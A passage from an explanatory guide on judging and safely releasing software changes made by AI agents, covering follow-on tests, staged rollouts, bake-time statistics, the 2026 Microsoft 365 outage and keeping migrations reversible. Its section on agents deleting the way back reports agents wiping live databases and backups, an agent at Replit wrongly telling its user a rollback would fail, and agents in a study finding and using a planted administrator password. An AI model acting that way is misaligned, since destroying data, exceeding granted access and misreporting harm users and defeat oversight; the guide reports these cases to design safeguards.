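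Steps 4 to 6 need 28 agent runs. Among the newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the average cost of a step ranges from $0.91 for GPT-6.1 Sol to $7.91 for Fable 5.1, so the runs would cost between about $25 and $220 in total. Some older and smaller models cost less. People's time costs more than the runs, since writing six changes with good tests could take a day or two, and participants in the trial typically needed two to three hours to make one change by hand. The full test is worth paying for when the shop expects to extend the code for years. For a smaller module, one run each of two changes may be enough to reveal a serious weakness, and a script that will run once needs no follow-on test.

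### Changes nobody listed

The test covers only changes that somebody imagined. If the shop starts renting out equipment, it may have to charge for the return journey as well, and no task on the list would have tested that. The shop can check how well it usually predicts changes by comparing last year's list of planned features with the changes it actually made. If few of them match, a pass deserves less confidence.

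Follow-on tasks would not have found the broken refund report either, because the fault was outside the submitted code. A successor could have added new reports to the new order tables without learning about the old finance program.

The agent that eventually changes the code will also differ from the one in the test. A model released two years from now may easily extend code that today's agents can't, so a failed test can overstate how hard later changes will be. The test can also understate the difficulty, because it makes only four changes in sequence, far fewer than a busy module receives in a year, and most of the damage in the long benchmarks appeared late in the sequence. The shop should therefore replace "never extended to a second currency" in the module's record with the exact changes it tried, the model that made them and the date.

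## Releasing an infrastructure change in stages

A developer can try later changes to the shipping module on a throwaway copy, but the new database has to handle real orders. The shop can move customers to it gradually. In a staged rollout, an operator releases a change to a small share of machines or users and increases that share in steps as long as nothing goes wrong. The wait between steps is called the bake time.

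The shop could start by using the new tables for 1% of its customers. Until the rollout ends, it would also write every order to the old tables so it could switch back.

### From one machine to every region

In June 2020, Amazon engineer Clare Liguori described the company's rollouts in an article. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the article in *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) and reprinted it in comments to NIST, the US standards agency (AWS, 2021). AWS groups its data centres into regions, each containing several separate sites called Availability Zones.

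A change first goes through automated tests in copies of the live system. The last copy has the same settings and alarms as the live system. There, the new version runs on one machine beside the old version, typically for 30 minutes or an hour. Anyone moving data needs to test both versions together, because the new code may write records that the old code can't read. The change then reaches customers in waves.

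| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, at the start of every wave | One machine, usually handling at most 10% of local requests | 1 hour |
| First wave | One quiet region, one Availability Zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One busy region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Three regions, then up to 12, then the rest | 2 to 4 hours each |

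A typical change at Amazon reaches every region in four or five business days, and changes to the largest or most critical services take longer. Amazon may have changed these figures since 2020. The wait after the first wave is the longest because a fault that appears then affects few customers. The second wave goes to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Releasing to all 76 zones one at a time would have been safer but could have taken weeks.

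Nobody normally watches these releases. If failed requests, slow responses or memory use pass a set limit, an alarm goes off and the release system restores the previous version, often starting before the on-call engineer has begun working on the problem. Because releases are normally unwatched, most start only during working hours, and many teams avoid Fridays.

One machine can fail often without raising the overall failure rate much. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail, and the new version fails on 5% of its requests. If it handles a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises only to about 0.6%, and an alarm set at 1% does not go off. AWS therefore adds a separate alarm for the one machine. It also reverses a release when an alarm goes off in any of the team's other services, since a change to one program may break another that depends on it. The shop needs an alarm for orders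 in the new tables alone, and others for the warehouse and accounting programs that read them.

The release system is software too, and may have latent defects. Microsoft used to release each change to its sign-in service in stages, first to a test group without customer data and then to four more groups over several days. In September 2020, a defect in the release system sent an untested update to all the groups at once, as ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports. The automatic reversal then failed because the release system's records were corrupt.

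### How many orders a stage needs

Engineers learn little about a shop's software by waiting an hour at night, when nobody is buying. Amazon's bake times therefore also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, though that is enough to reveal only common faults.

Suppose a fault in the new tables makes one order in 10,000 fail at random. If each order fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* orders is

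1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one failure is about 1% after 100 orders and 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, after 1,000. For a 95% chance, the shop needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 orders.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when nothing has failed. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the shop would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure by now. So after 100 requests without a failure, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence.

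*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day at each stage. The table applies that schedule to the shop, assuming it takes 20,000 orders a day and the fault affects one in 10,000.

| Day | Customers on new tables | Orders there so far | Chance the fault has shown | With no failures, rules out rates above |
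|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 200 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 1,200 | 11% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 20% | 5,200 | 41% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 50% | 15,200 | 78% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 100% | 35,200 | 97% | 0.009% |

When the shop moves half its customers on day 4, there is still a 59% chance that the fault has not appeared. Small stages don't help much with a fault this rare, because the first failure comes after 10,000 orders on average, whether those orders arrive in a day or a month. Staging helps far more with a fault that affects many orders. If every order in the new tables failed and the shop took an hour to react, it would lose about 8 orders at the 1% stage, compared with more than 800 after a full switch.

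The figure of 30,000 also depends on somebody recognising the first failure. If 1% of orders fail anyway, mostly because banks decline cards, the fault raises the failure rate from 1.00% to 1.01%. Comparing failure rates would take about 15 million orders on each layout for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the shop would need more than four years to collect them. The shop should instead look for something that never happens when the change works correctly, such as an order total that differs between the old and new layouts, because a single case would be enough to stop the rollout.

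### Checking the results every hour

Many problems don't produce such a clear signal. Pages sometimes load slowly on any version, for example, so the shop has to compare the new version with the old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this with canary tests. Netflix randomly assigns a small part of the traffic to either the new version or a fresh copy of the old one, and software compares the two groups.

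An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator uses it once. Operators want to check repeatedly because every hour of delay exposes more customers to a possible fault, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. With ten evenly spaced checks on accumulating data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%. At that rate, a team that releases ten sound changes a day would wrongly reverse about two of them and would soon stop trusting the alarm. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers were repeating tests designed to be used once.

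A sequential test keeps its false alarm rate no matter how often the operator checks the results. Uber's test calculates how much more likely the data would be if the two versions differed than if they didn't, averaged over a range of possible differences. If there is no difference, this ratio averages 1 at every point, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every order and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20.

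The protection costs some precision. Let *V* be the variance of the measured difference between the two averages, which shrinks as data accumulate, and let τ be the variance of the range of differences that the test considers. The interval that Zhao and colleagues use is the measured difference plus or minus

√[ (*V*(*V* + τ) / τ) × (−2 ln α − ln(*V* / (*V* + τ))) ],

where α is the false alarm rate. With α at 5%, this is never less than about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval, which is 1.96√*V* on each side. Matching the ordinary test's precision takes at least 2.4 times as much data. In return, the operator can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is clear.

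The calculation assumes that observations are independent. At Uber they weren't, because one person may open the app many times, and those visits resemble one another. Zhao and colleagues randomly split a week of real data into two groups with no true difference and ran the test every hour. Without a correction, the sequential test raised too many false alarms. The researchers brought the false-alarm rate below 5% by dividing the users into ten sets, recalculating the average with each set left out in turn, and estimating the variance from the spread of the results. The shop should likewise assign customers, not single orders, to the new tables.

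Uber's test compares averages, which Lindon and colleagues consider too narrow. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making a few people with slow connections wait much longer, and they may be the ones closest to cancelling. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays, which also takes a lot of data. For a single look at *n* independent observations, the margin of error on the share of delays below any limit is √(ln(2/α) / (2*n*)), or 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 observations and α at 5%. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,000 observations.

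A sequential test of a healthy release may never end, since there is no difference to find. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that stops it once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Small differences can still accumulate. If an alarm responds only to slowdowns of 2% or more, thirty releases that each slow pages by 1% will all pass, and together they will make pages about 35% slower. The shop can guard against this with a fixed limit on page speed, or by comparing the current version with one from several months ago.

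A clean rollout is also evidence only that a change does no harm, though the operator started out wanting to know whether it would succeed. Zhao and colleagues say engineers use a staged rollout to find out whether a change does harm and an ordinary experiment to find out whether it succeeds. In Uber's example, nobody is left on the old version at the 100% stage, so engineers no longer have a comparison group for detecting harm that builds up slowly.

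### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft 365 includes the email service Exchange Online and Teams, a service for messages and meetings. In July 2026 Microsoft began releasing a fix to its gateways, the servers through which customers reach many of these services. The gradual release took several weeks and caused no visible problems. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026).

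The fix contained a latent defect in the way servers handled incoming connections. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks competed for one lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, since more tasks could compete at once. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Concentrating on weaker machines made this fault harder to see, though it would be a sensible way to find out when a server runs out of processing power.

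According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final review of 20 November, three conditions together triggered the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft describes the combination as "within normal operating parameters" and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

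Teams traffic moved first, at 01:07 UTC, when a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams to switch automatically to the gateways it shared with Exchange Online, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports. Microsoft had taken nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of service to install the latest version of its software. Lamanna's earlier statement had attributed this to an unrelated problem the day before. With 14% of servers missing, the same traffic puts about 16% more load on each of the rest, so this routine release helped to expose the defect in an earlier one.

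The servers kept working for another 15 hours, until the North American peak. At 16:20 UTC they began to fail. Microsoft's systems sent each failed server's traffic to the others, which made those more likely to fail too. When North American capacity ran out, the traffic moved to other regions and caused failures there. A separate fault disabled the barriers between groups of servers that should have contained the damage. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

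El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers took three hours to establish that they were short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. They reversed the faulty change on part of the system at 07:20 the next morning. By then the change was too old for Microsoft's usual tools to reverse quickly, so the engineers had to write an update. They also had to restart each server twice. Servers that came back too early failed again under a backlog of requests.

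The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on 13 November. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals, and cites an estimate of $7 billion in losses. Microsoft found no permanently lost business email.

Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause, so the outage is not evidence about the quality of agents' work. But an agent's change to a gateway or database would go through the same kind of release and could fail in the same way.

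### Why a longer wait would not have helped

The July release had easily passed by the usual standards. Three months is about 180 times Amazon's 12-hour wait after the first regional wave. The gateways must have handled so many requests in that time that the 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate close to zero.

But the rule assumes that future requests will arrive under the same conditions as past ones. The overall failure rate is an average,

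*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

where *p*ᵢ is the failure rate under condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of requests that arrive under it. If no request in the rollout arrives at peak load with extra Teams traffic and a seventh of the servers missing, the weight for that condition is zero, and its failure rate could be anything up to 100%. More requests under ordinary conditions make the estimate for those conditions more precise and reveal nothing about the missing one.

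As with the quarter-end programs, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of occasions, which is usually too small for the 3/*n* approximation. After *n* trouble-free occasions, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). One trouble-free occasion rules out only failure rates above 95%, and three rule out rates above 63%. Knowing how a fault works can make a single occasion much more informative. A report that looks for a missing column will fail every time it runs, so one success rules out that fault. A lock that fails only when many requests coincide may need several trials.

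Bake time is useful for testing a change under conditions that return often. A night includes the backup, and a week includes the weekend, so the shop has good reason to wait that long. Even a long bake can easily miss a rare combination of conditions. Suppose the shop's database switches to its standby on one day in 50 and, independently, runs short of capacity on one day in 20. Both happen on the same day about once in 1,000 days, so a 100-day bake has about a 10% chance of including such a day, and a 200-day bake has about an 18% chance.

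An event counts as evidence that a change works only if the system is in its final form when the event happens. The shop's rollout, for example, might have hidden the broken refund report. While the shop writes every order to both layouts, the finance program still finds its column in the old one. If the quarter ended during that period, the report would run correctly, and the shop might tick "first quarter-end" off its event list. The report would then break a quarter later, after the shop had stopped filling the old layout.

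### Creating the missing conditions

The shop has three main ways to create a rare condition instead of waiting for it, and each has a drawback.

An operator can force a failover. For Microsoft, the equivalent would have been to move Teams traffic to the shared gateways on purpose, with engineers watching and ready to move it back. The exercise may cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Starting with one region or at a quiet hour can limit the damage, but the quiet hour weakens the test. The shop's criterion, for example, uses a planned failover on a quiet morning, which would show that the standby database works but not that it works during a sale.

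A peak-load test fills that gap. The shop can record the orders from its busiest day and replay them faster on a test copy, without charging any cards or sending any emails. The test needs the right mix of requests as well as enough of them, since a million page views won't trigger a fault in refunds. For the test to be realistic, the copy has to be nearly as large as the live system, at least for a few hours. Somebody also has to build it, remove customers' personal details and keep it up to date. AWS describes only a short load test before release, and only for some services.

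The third measure is to test on the newest hardware as well as the weakest. A one-machine stage tests only one type of machine, so an operator with four types needs to test one of each. A company that rents its servers can do this cheaply by renting the largest type for an afternoon. This is harder for a company that owns its servers, because the newest machines are usually the ones it most wants to use for customers.

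Testing each condition separately would probably have missed Microsoft's defect, because no single condition was enough to cause the outage. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations. The shop can start with the worst case by replaying its peak traffic on the largest machines, with one server switched off and a failover in progress. If conditions only ever add strain, passing this test covers the milder combinations too. But one condition sometimes hides another, as when a failover moves traffic away from the faulty machines, so the shop should also test the conditions in pairs if practical, which takes six more runs for four conditions.

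For the migration, the shop could combine these tests with its customer stages as follows.

| Stage | Customers on new tables | The shop moves on when |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy without the old layout | None | The worst-case test passes on every machine type, and every scheduled program has run |
| First customers | 1% | 200 orders match in both layouts, and one nightly backup has succeeded |
| Small share | 5% | Another 1,000 orders and 100 refunds match |
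| Half | 50% | 30,000 orders match, and a weekend has passed |
| Everyone | 100% | The events in the completion criterion have happened with the old layout no longer filled |

The shop stays at 50% for at least three days so that a fault affecting one order in 10,000 will probably appear before the other half of its customers move. That half is then unaffected while the shop repairs the fault, although the wait doesn't reduce the number of orders that pass through the new tables before the first failure.

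These tests won't find every fault, so an operator also needs to limit the damage from the ones they miss. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide gateway capacity into separate parts, and change what Teams traffic does when a gateway fails. IBTimes UK also lists load shedding, in which overloaded servers refuse some requests so they can keep answering the rest. Separate zones need more spare machines because one zone can't borrow freely from another, and load shedding turns some customers away.

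Slow releases also delay urgent repairs. In a separate incident at Microsoft, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every server. The company now wants to release urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detection, which would leave almost no bake time. At Amazon, a team could shorten the waits in an emergency, but only after very senior engineers had examined the change. The team also held back other changes and watched the release in person, and the fix still went through every stage. The shop can adopt the same rule before an emergency by naming the person who may shorten a wait.

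## Keeping a change reversible while evidence comes in

A staged rollout limits how many customers a fault reaches in the first days. By day 80, when the refund report breaks, every customer has been on the new tables for weeks. The shop may then want to return to the old layout, or at least read the quarter's refunds from it. It can do so only if it has kept the change reversible since day 0.

### What makes a checkpoint real

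A reversible checkpoint is a saved state with a tested way of returning to it. It also needs a stated date or event after which returning will no longer be possible. Without one, somebody may delete the saved state early to free space, or rely on it long after it has stopped working.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the person or program restoring it must already have the power to do so without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

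The shop's completion criterion requires the old order table to stay in place, read-only. On day 0, that table is a nearly complete checkpoint. A week later, it is missing a week of orders, and customers have received parcels and refunds based on the new records.

Undoing a change can also destroy good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file and someone else change it afterwards, then tried to undo the program's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's changes. Merging the versions kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. For the shop, every order since day 0 is later work that restoring a saved copy could erase.

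AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends automating rollback, aiming to complete it within five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. It advises teams to return to a version they have marked as good, because the previous version may be only an hour old and unproven. The guidance covers the agent's own configuration, such as its instructions and permissions, so restoring last month's agent would leave the shop's orders where they are. It also warns that a rollback written six months ago and never run may not work, which is true of database rollbacks too.

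### Restoring, compensating and switching off

People use "undo" for three different things.

| | Example at the shop | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a state | Puts all orders, including recent ones, back in the old layout | Whatever customers have already seen or received |
| Compensating for an effect | Refunds a customer whom the new software charged twice | The customer went without the money for a week |
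| Switching a feature off | Points the website back at the old table | Every record written while the feature was on |

Switching a change off is the fastest option, but operators often mistake it for restoring the previous state. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that a switch doesn't help if the old code path reads a database column that somebody has since dropped. The switch also has to exist before the failure, because adding one during an outage requires a new release.

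Compensating actions also need to be planned in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), *SagaLLM* writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a workflow, and runs those actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. Before the agent takes a step, *POLAR* looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, and blocks the step if reversal seems too unlikely.

Most of this research deals with mistakes found while the agent is still working. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, restores the agent's working context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that the environment is harder to restore because an operator can always cut back an agent's context, which is only data, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents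 with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. The shop's problem on day 80 is reversing outside effects, so it has to borrow methods from ordinary software engineering.

### Preparing the readers before changing the writers

An article by AWS engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri explains how Amazon splits a risky change of data format into two reversible ones. Suppose a group of servers stores records in a format called XML, and the team wants to use another, JSON. In a single gradual release, the first servers to change would write JSON that the others couldn't read. The team therefore proceeds as follows:

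1. In the Prepare phase, it updates every server to read both formats, while all of them continue to write XML.
2. It waits, usually for a few days, until it is confident that nobody will need the original software.
3. In the Activate phase, it switches the servers to writing JSON. If something goes wrong, it returns them to the Prepare version, which can read everything written in the meantime.

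The team can reverse either phase but not both, because the original software can't read JSON. It also has to keep support for reading XML until it has rewritten every old record, which is called backfilling.

The order matters even when only one number changes. Suppose servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in that time. If a release changes the interval to ten seconds, servers still running the old version will close their connections to the updated ones. The safe sequence is to make every server tolerate a ten-second gap before any server sends signals less often.

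A two-phase change depends on preparing every reader. During one such change to Amazon's DynamoDB database service, Pokkunuri checked that each phase had succeeded on every server. Amazon could do this because it had a list of the servers. The shop had no complete list of the programs that read its orders, so a two-phase change would have missed the finance program, just as the original migration did.

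The expand-then-contract method suits the shop better because it keeps the data in both formats during the change, so a program that isn't ready for the new format can still read the old one. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* divides the method into three releases: add the new structure beside the old one, move programs and data across, and remove the old structure once nothing depends on it. In the version Hodgson (2023) describes, the program that writes the records starts by writing each one to both structures (a dual write).

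But as in the staged rollout, the dual write would mask the broken refund report. The shop can avoid this by hiding the old table instead of abandoning it.

| Step | What the shop does | How it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Adds the new tables, copies the old orders and writes each new order to both layouts | Stops writing to the new tables |
| Move the readers | Switches the website, warehouse and scheduled programs to the new tables, in stages | Points them at the old table again |
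| Hide | Renames the old table and blocks every ordinary program from reading it, but keeps filling it | Restores the name and the access |
| Contract | Stops filling the old table after final acceptance, then deletes it | Converts the orders back with a script |

On day 80 the refund report still fails, but the hidden table holds every refund of the quarter. The head of engineering gives the finance program access to that table, and the report runs the same day. A developer then rewrites the program without a deadline, and nobody has to reverse the migration. When a fault appears this late, repairing it is usually better than reversing the migration, and the old layout is most useful for giving developers time to make the repair.

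At hand-over, the shop should test whether it can roll the change back. Amazon tests this on a copy of its system by updating half the servers, then all of them, and then returning them to the old version through the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every batch job to run at least once. For the shop, that would include the quarter-end programs. Pokkunuri describes two test systems that missed faults because old and new versions never ran side by side. One had a single server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once.

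### How the way back closes

Suppose the shop takes 2,000 orders a day, fewer than in the rollout example, and stops filling the old table on day 0. To reverse the change, it would have to convert 2,000 orders back to the old layout on day 1, or 160,000 on day 80.

A script can convert that many orders back in minutes, if somebody has written and tested one. The agent should therefore submit a reverse script with the migration, while it still has both layouts in its context. The main difficulty is orders that don't fit the old table, which has room for only one payment and one refund per order, while the new tables allow several. If one order in 200 has several payments or several refunds, 800 orders will have no exact equivalent in the old table by day 80. Sorting them out by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 67 hours.

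Dual writing reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it, because an order with two refunds doesn't fit in the old row even on day 1. The shop can hold back the new features until final acceptance, or store the extra details in a spare column.

Other changes also come to depend on the new layout. If developers build one change a week on the new tables, there will be eleven by day 80. Even if each has a 90% chance of working after a return to the old layout, the chance that all eleven will is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The tools for reversing changes also have limits. In the Microsoft 365 outage, engineers couldn't quickly reverse a months-old change with their usual tools.

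Ordinary backups expire even sooner. According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, its managed database service keeps automated backups for at most 35 days. The default is seven days for a database created through the web console, but only one day for a database created with code or from the command line, as an agent would usually do. According to *Data recovery*, Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the plan. Replit also warns that restoring a database doesn't restore the code that uses it, so the operator has to restore both to the same point in time.

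On day 80, none of these backups would go back to day 0. A snapshot the shop took manually on day 0 might still exist, but restoring it alone would discard 160,000 orders.

### What it costs to keep both layouts

Running both layouts costs money for storage, extra writes and somebody's time to check that the two still agree. Suppose this comes to $40 a day, the shop earns $40,000 a day, and a fault forces it to go back to the old layout. If the hidden table is up to date, the shop loses half a day of earnings, or $20,000. Without the table, it loses three days of earnings and spends another $30,000 on staff, or $150,000 in total. The hidden table therefore saves $130,000 each time the shop needs it.

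The earlier estimates put the chance of a latent defect at 10% on day 0, 5.0% after 30 quiet days, 4.3% on day 79 and 0.4% after a successful quarter-end. If half of such defects would force the shop back, the comparison looks like this:

| Decision | Cost of keeping the table | Chance of needing it | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 0, keep it until day 100 | $4,000 | 5.0% | $6,500 |
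| On day 30, keep it until day 100 | $2,800 | 2.5% | $3,250 |
| On day 79, keep it until day 100 | $840 | 2.2% | $2,800 |
| On day 100, keep it until day 200 | $4,000 | 0.2% | $260 |

On day 79 the table is worth more than three times what it will cost to keep, a better ratio than on day 0, because the quarter-end risk remains and the shop has only three more weeks of storage to pay for. An engineer who sees 79 days without a problem and a storage bill would be tempted to delete the table at the wrong time. The shop should delete it after the quarter-end.

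The table slightly overstates the benefit because its figures are based on every serious defect appearing before the deadline. It also leaves out some costs. A dual write can fail halfway, leaving an order in only one layout. Later changes to the order records take longer when developers must make them twice, and if a customer asks the shop to erase personal data, somebody has to remember to erase the hidden copy too. On day 0, keeping that copy is still the right decision if the chance of needing it is above 3.1%. For a spelling correction on the returns page, the ordinary version history is enough.

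### When agents delete the way back

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had encountered a mismatch in login details during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

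PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026). Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The backups were on the same volume as the database, and Crane's only other full copy was three months old.

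The hosting company, Railway, gives a slightly different account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups appear unavailable to the customer, while Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The company recovered all the data. Its website already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests and also delays the deletion of backups.

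In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback tools and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have tried the rollback, so rollback instructions should be in a document that somebody has tested.

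The facts are less settled in the third case, which involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters, the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. The newspaper reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

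Amazon blamed user error, in this case a role with the wrong permissions, and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. None of these accounts mentions lost data or deleted backups, but all describe somebody working with more access than the job required. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

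### Keeping the checkpoint out of the agent's reach

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS cases with a third, in which an agent deleted the database of the training site DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent couldn't reach.

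Their experiment suggests that backups are especially exposed. They gave four small open models routine jobs on nine kinds of database, using the default permissions. Protected records were permanently lost in 392 trials, and in 215 of those the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of those 215, the agent was following instructions to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. In the other 61, the agent was short of disk space and the backup was easy to drop. A renamed table that no program reads would look just as disposable to an agent tidying the shop's database.

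Restricting permissions protected the backups much better than the live records. On PostgreSQL, the number of trials with a permanent loss fell from 59 to 22 out of 432 when the agent could no longer drop tables. But the number that lost original records stayed at 21, because the agent could still delete rows. Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in one table, and agents with restricted permissions found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, though the PocketOS agent ran on one of the most capable models of its time.

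The agent should therefore never be able to delete its own checkpoint, and limiting its account isn't enough if it can find somebody else's password. The shop should keep a regularly updated copy of the old table under a separate account, with no credentials for that account stored anywhere the agent can read. Any deletion there should alert a named person and wait several days, because a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening may run out before anyone is back at work.

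When outcomes arrive late, a missing checkpoint can go unnoticed until someone needs it. If the agent deletes the old table on day 40, nobody will notice until they need it on day 80. A daily check that the table exists and contains yesterday's orders would catch this, and so would a monthly test of restoring from it.

The agent also shouldn't carry out the rollback, since restoring an old state can erase new orders. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool to request a rollback and give a reason, but the request can't change anything on its own. The shop can do the same and let the head of engineering decide.

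After a restoration, somebody should check user accounts as well as data. Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four databases, and the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered every protected record. But on two of the databases, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after recovery. Recovery was also as easy as possible, because nobody had added legitimate records since the backup.

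### Work that nobody can undo

Some effects can't simply be undone, even right away. The shop can delete an email from its own server, but the customer has already read it. It can close a public link to a customer list, but it can't retrieve the copies people have made. An app update stays on customers' phones until they install another one. If an agent designs the foundations of a new warehouse and a builder pours the concrete, changing the design means breaking up the concrete.

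An action can also be irreversible because of a rule. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests agents on a change that needs a committee's approval first, so the correct behaviour is to stop and wait. An agent that goes ahead can reset the record afterwards, but it can't undo having acted without approval.

Provisional acceptance means little for such work, because the shop can withdraw its acceptance but not the email. The evidence has to come before the point of no return, and the shop can require the following:

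1. The agent prepares everything up to the irreversible step and stops. For emails, it submits the final text and the list of recipients.
2. A named person approves exactly that version. If the agent changes a word or adds a recipient, the approval lapses.
3. If the work can be divided, the first part goes to a small group. The shop emails 100 customers and waits a day before writing to the other 50,000. Builders do something similar when an engineer inspects the steel before anyone pours the concrete.
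4. The system holds the action for a set time, such as an hour for an email, so that somebody can still cancel it.
5. The compensation is ready in advance, such as a correction to send, a refund script or the name of the person who will report a data leak.

To limit disclosure, the shop should restrict what the agent can send out after it has read customer data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a gate that does this. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the gate would have required approval for that action. A simpler rule that requires approval only for changes would have done so in 18. In the other 11, the gate would have required approval because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out.

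Such gates trigger many approval requests. In 1,209 ordinary runs without an attack, this one would have triggered 1,904, or about one for every five actions. A person who sees that many requests will soon approve them without reading. People also disagree about which actions are reversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings of agents' tools, with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the original draft, and most of the rest were stricter. The shop should treat doubtful actions as irreversible at first, and move them to a lower class only after somebody has tested how to undo them. Moving them reduces the number of requests, so the person approving them has time to read each one.

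Deleting the old order table makes the migration irreversible in practice. Before deleting it, the shop checks that the quarter-end report is correct, that every old order has a match in the new tables and that no program has tried to read the old table since the last repair. The shop can still keep a final export in cheap storage, but nobody will maintain a script for loading it back into a system that keeps changing, so the shop should record the migration as irreversible.

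## Judging a research direction before its results are in

If the battery coating proves useless, the laboratory can't recover the year or the money it spent on tests, and it may have passed over a better idea. It therefore needs to decide in advance how much evidence it wants before each further payment.

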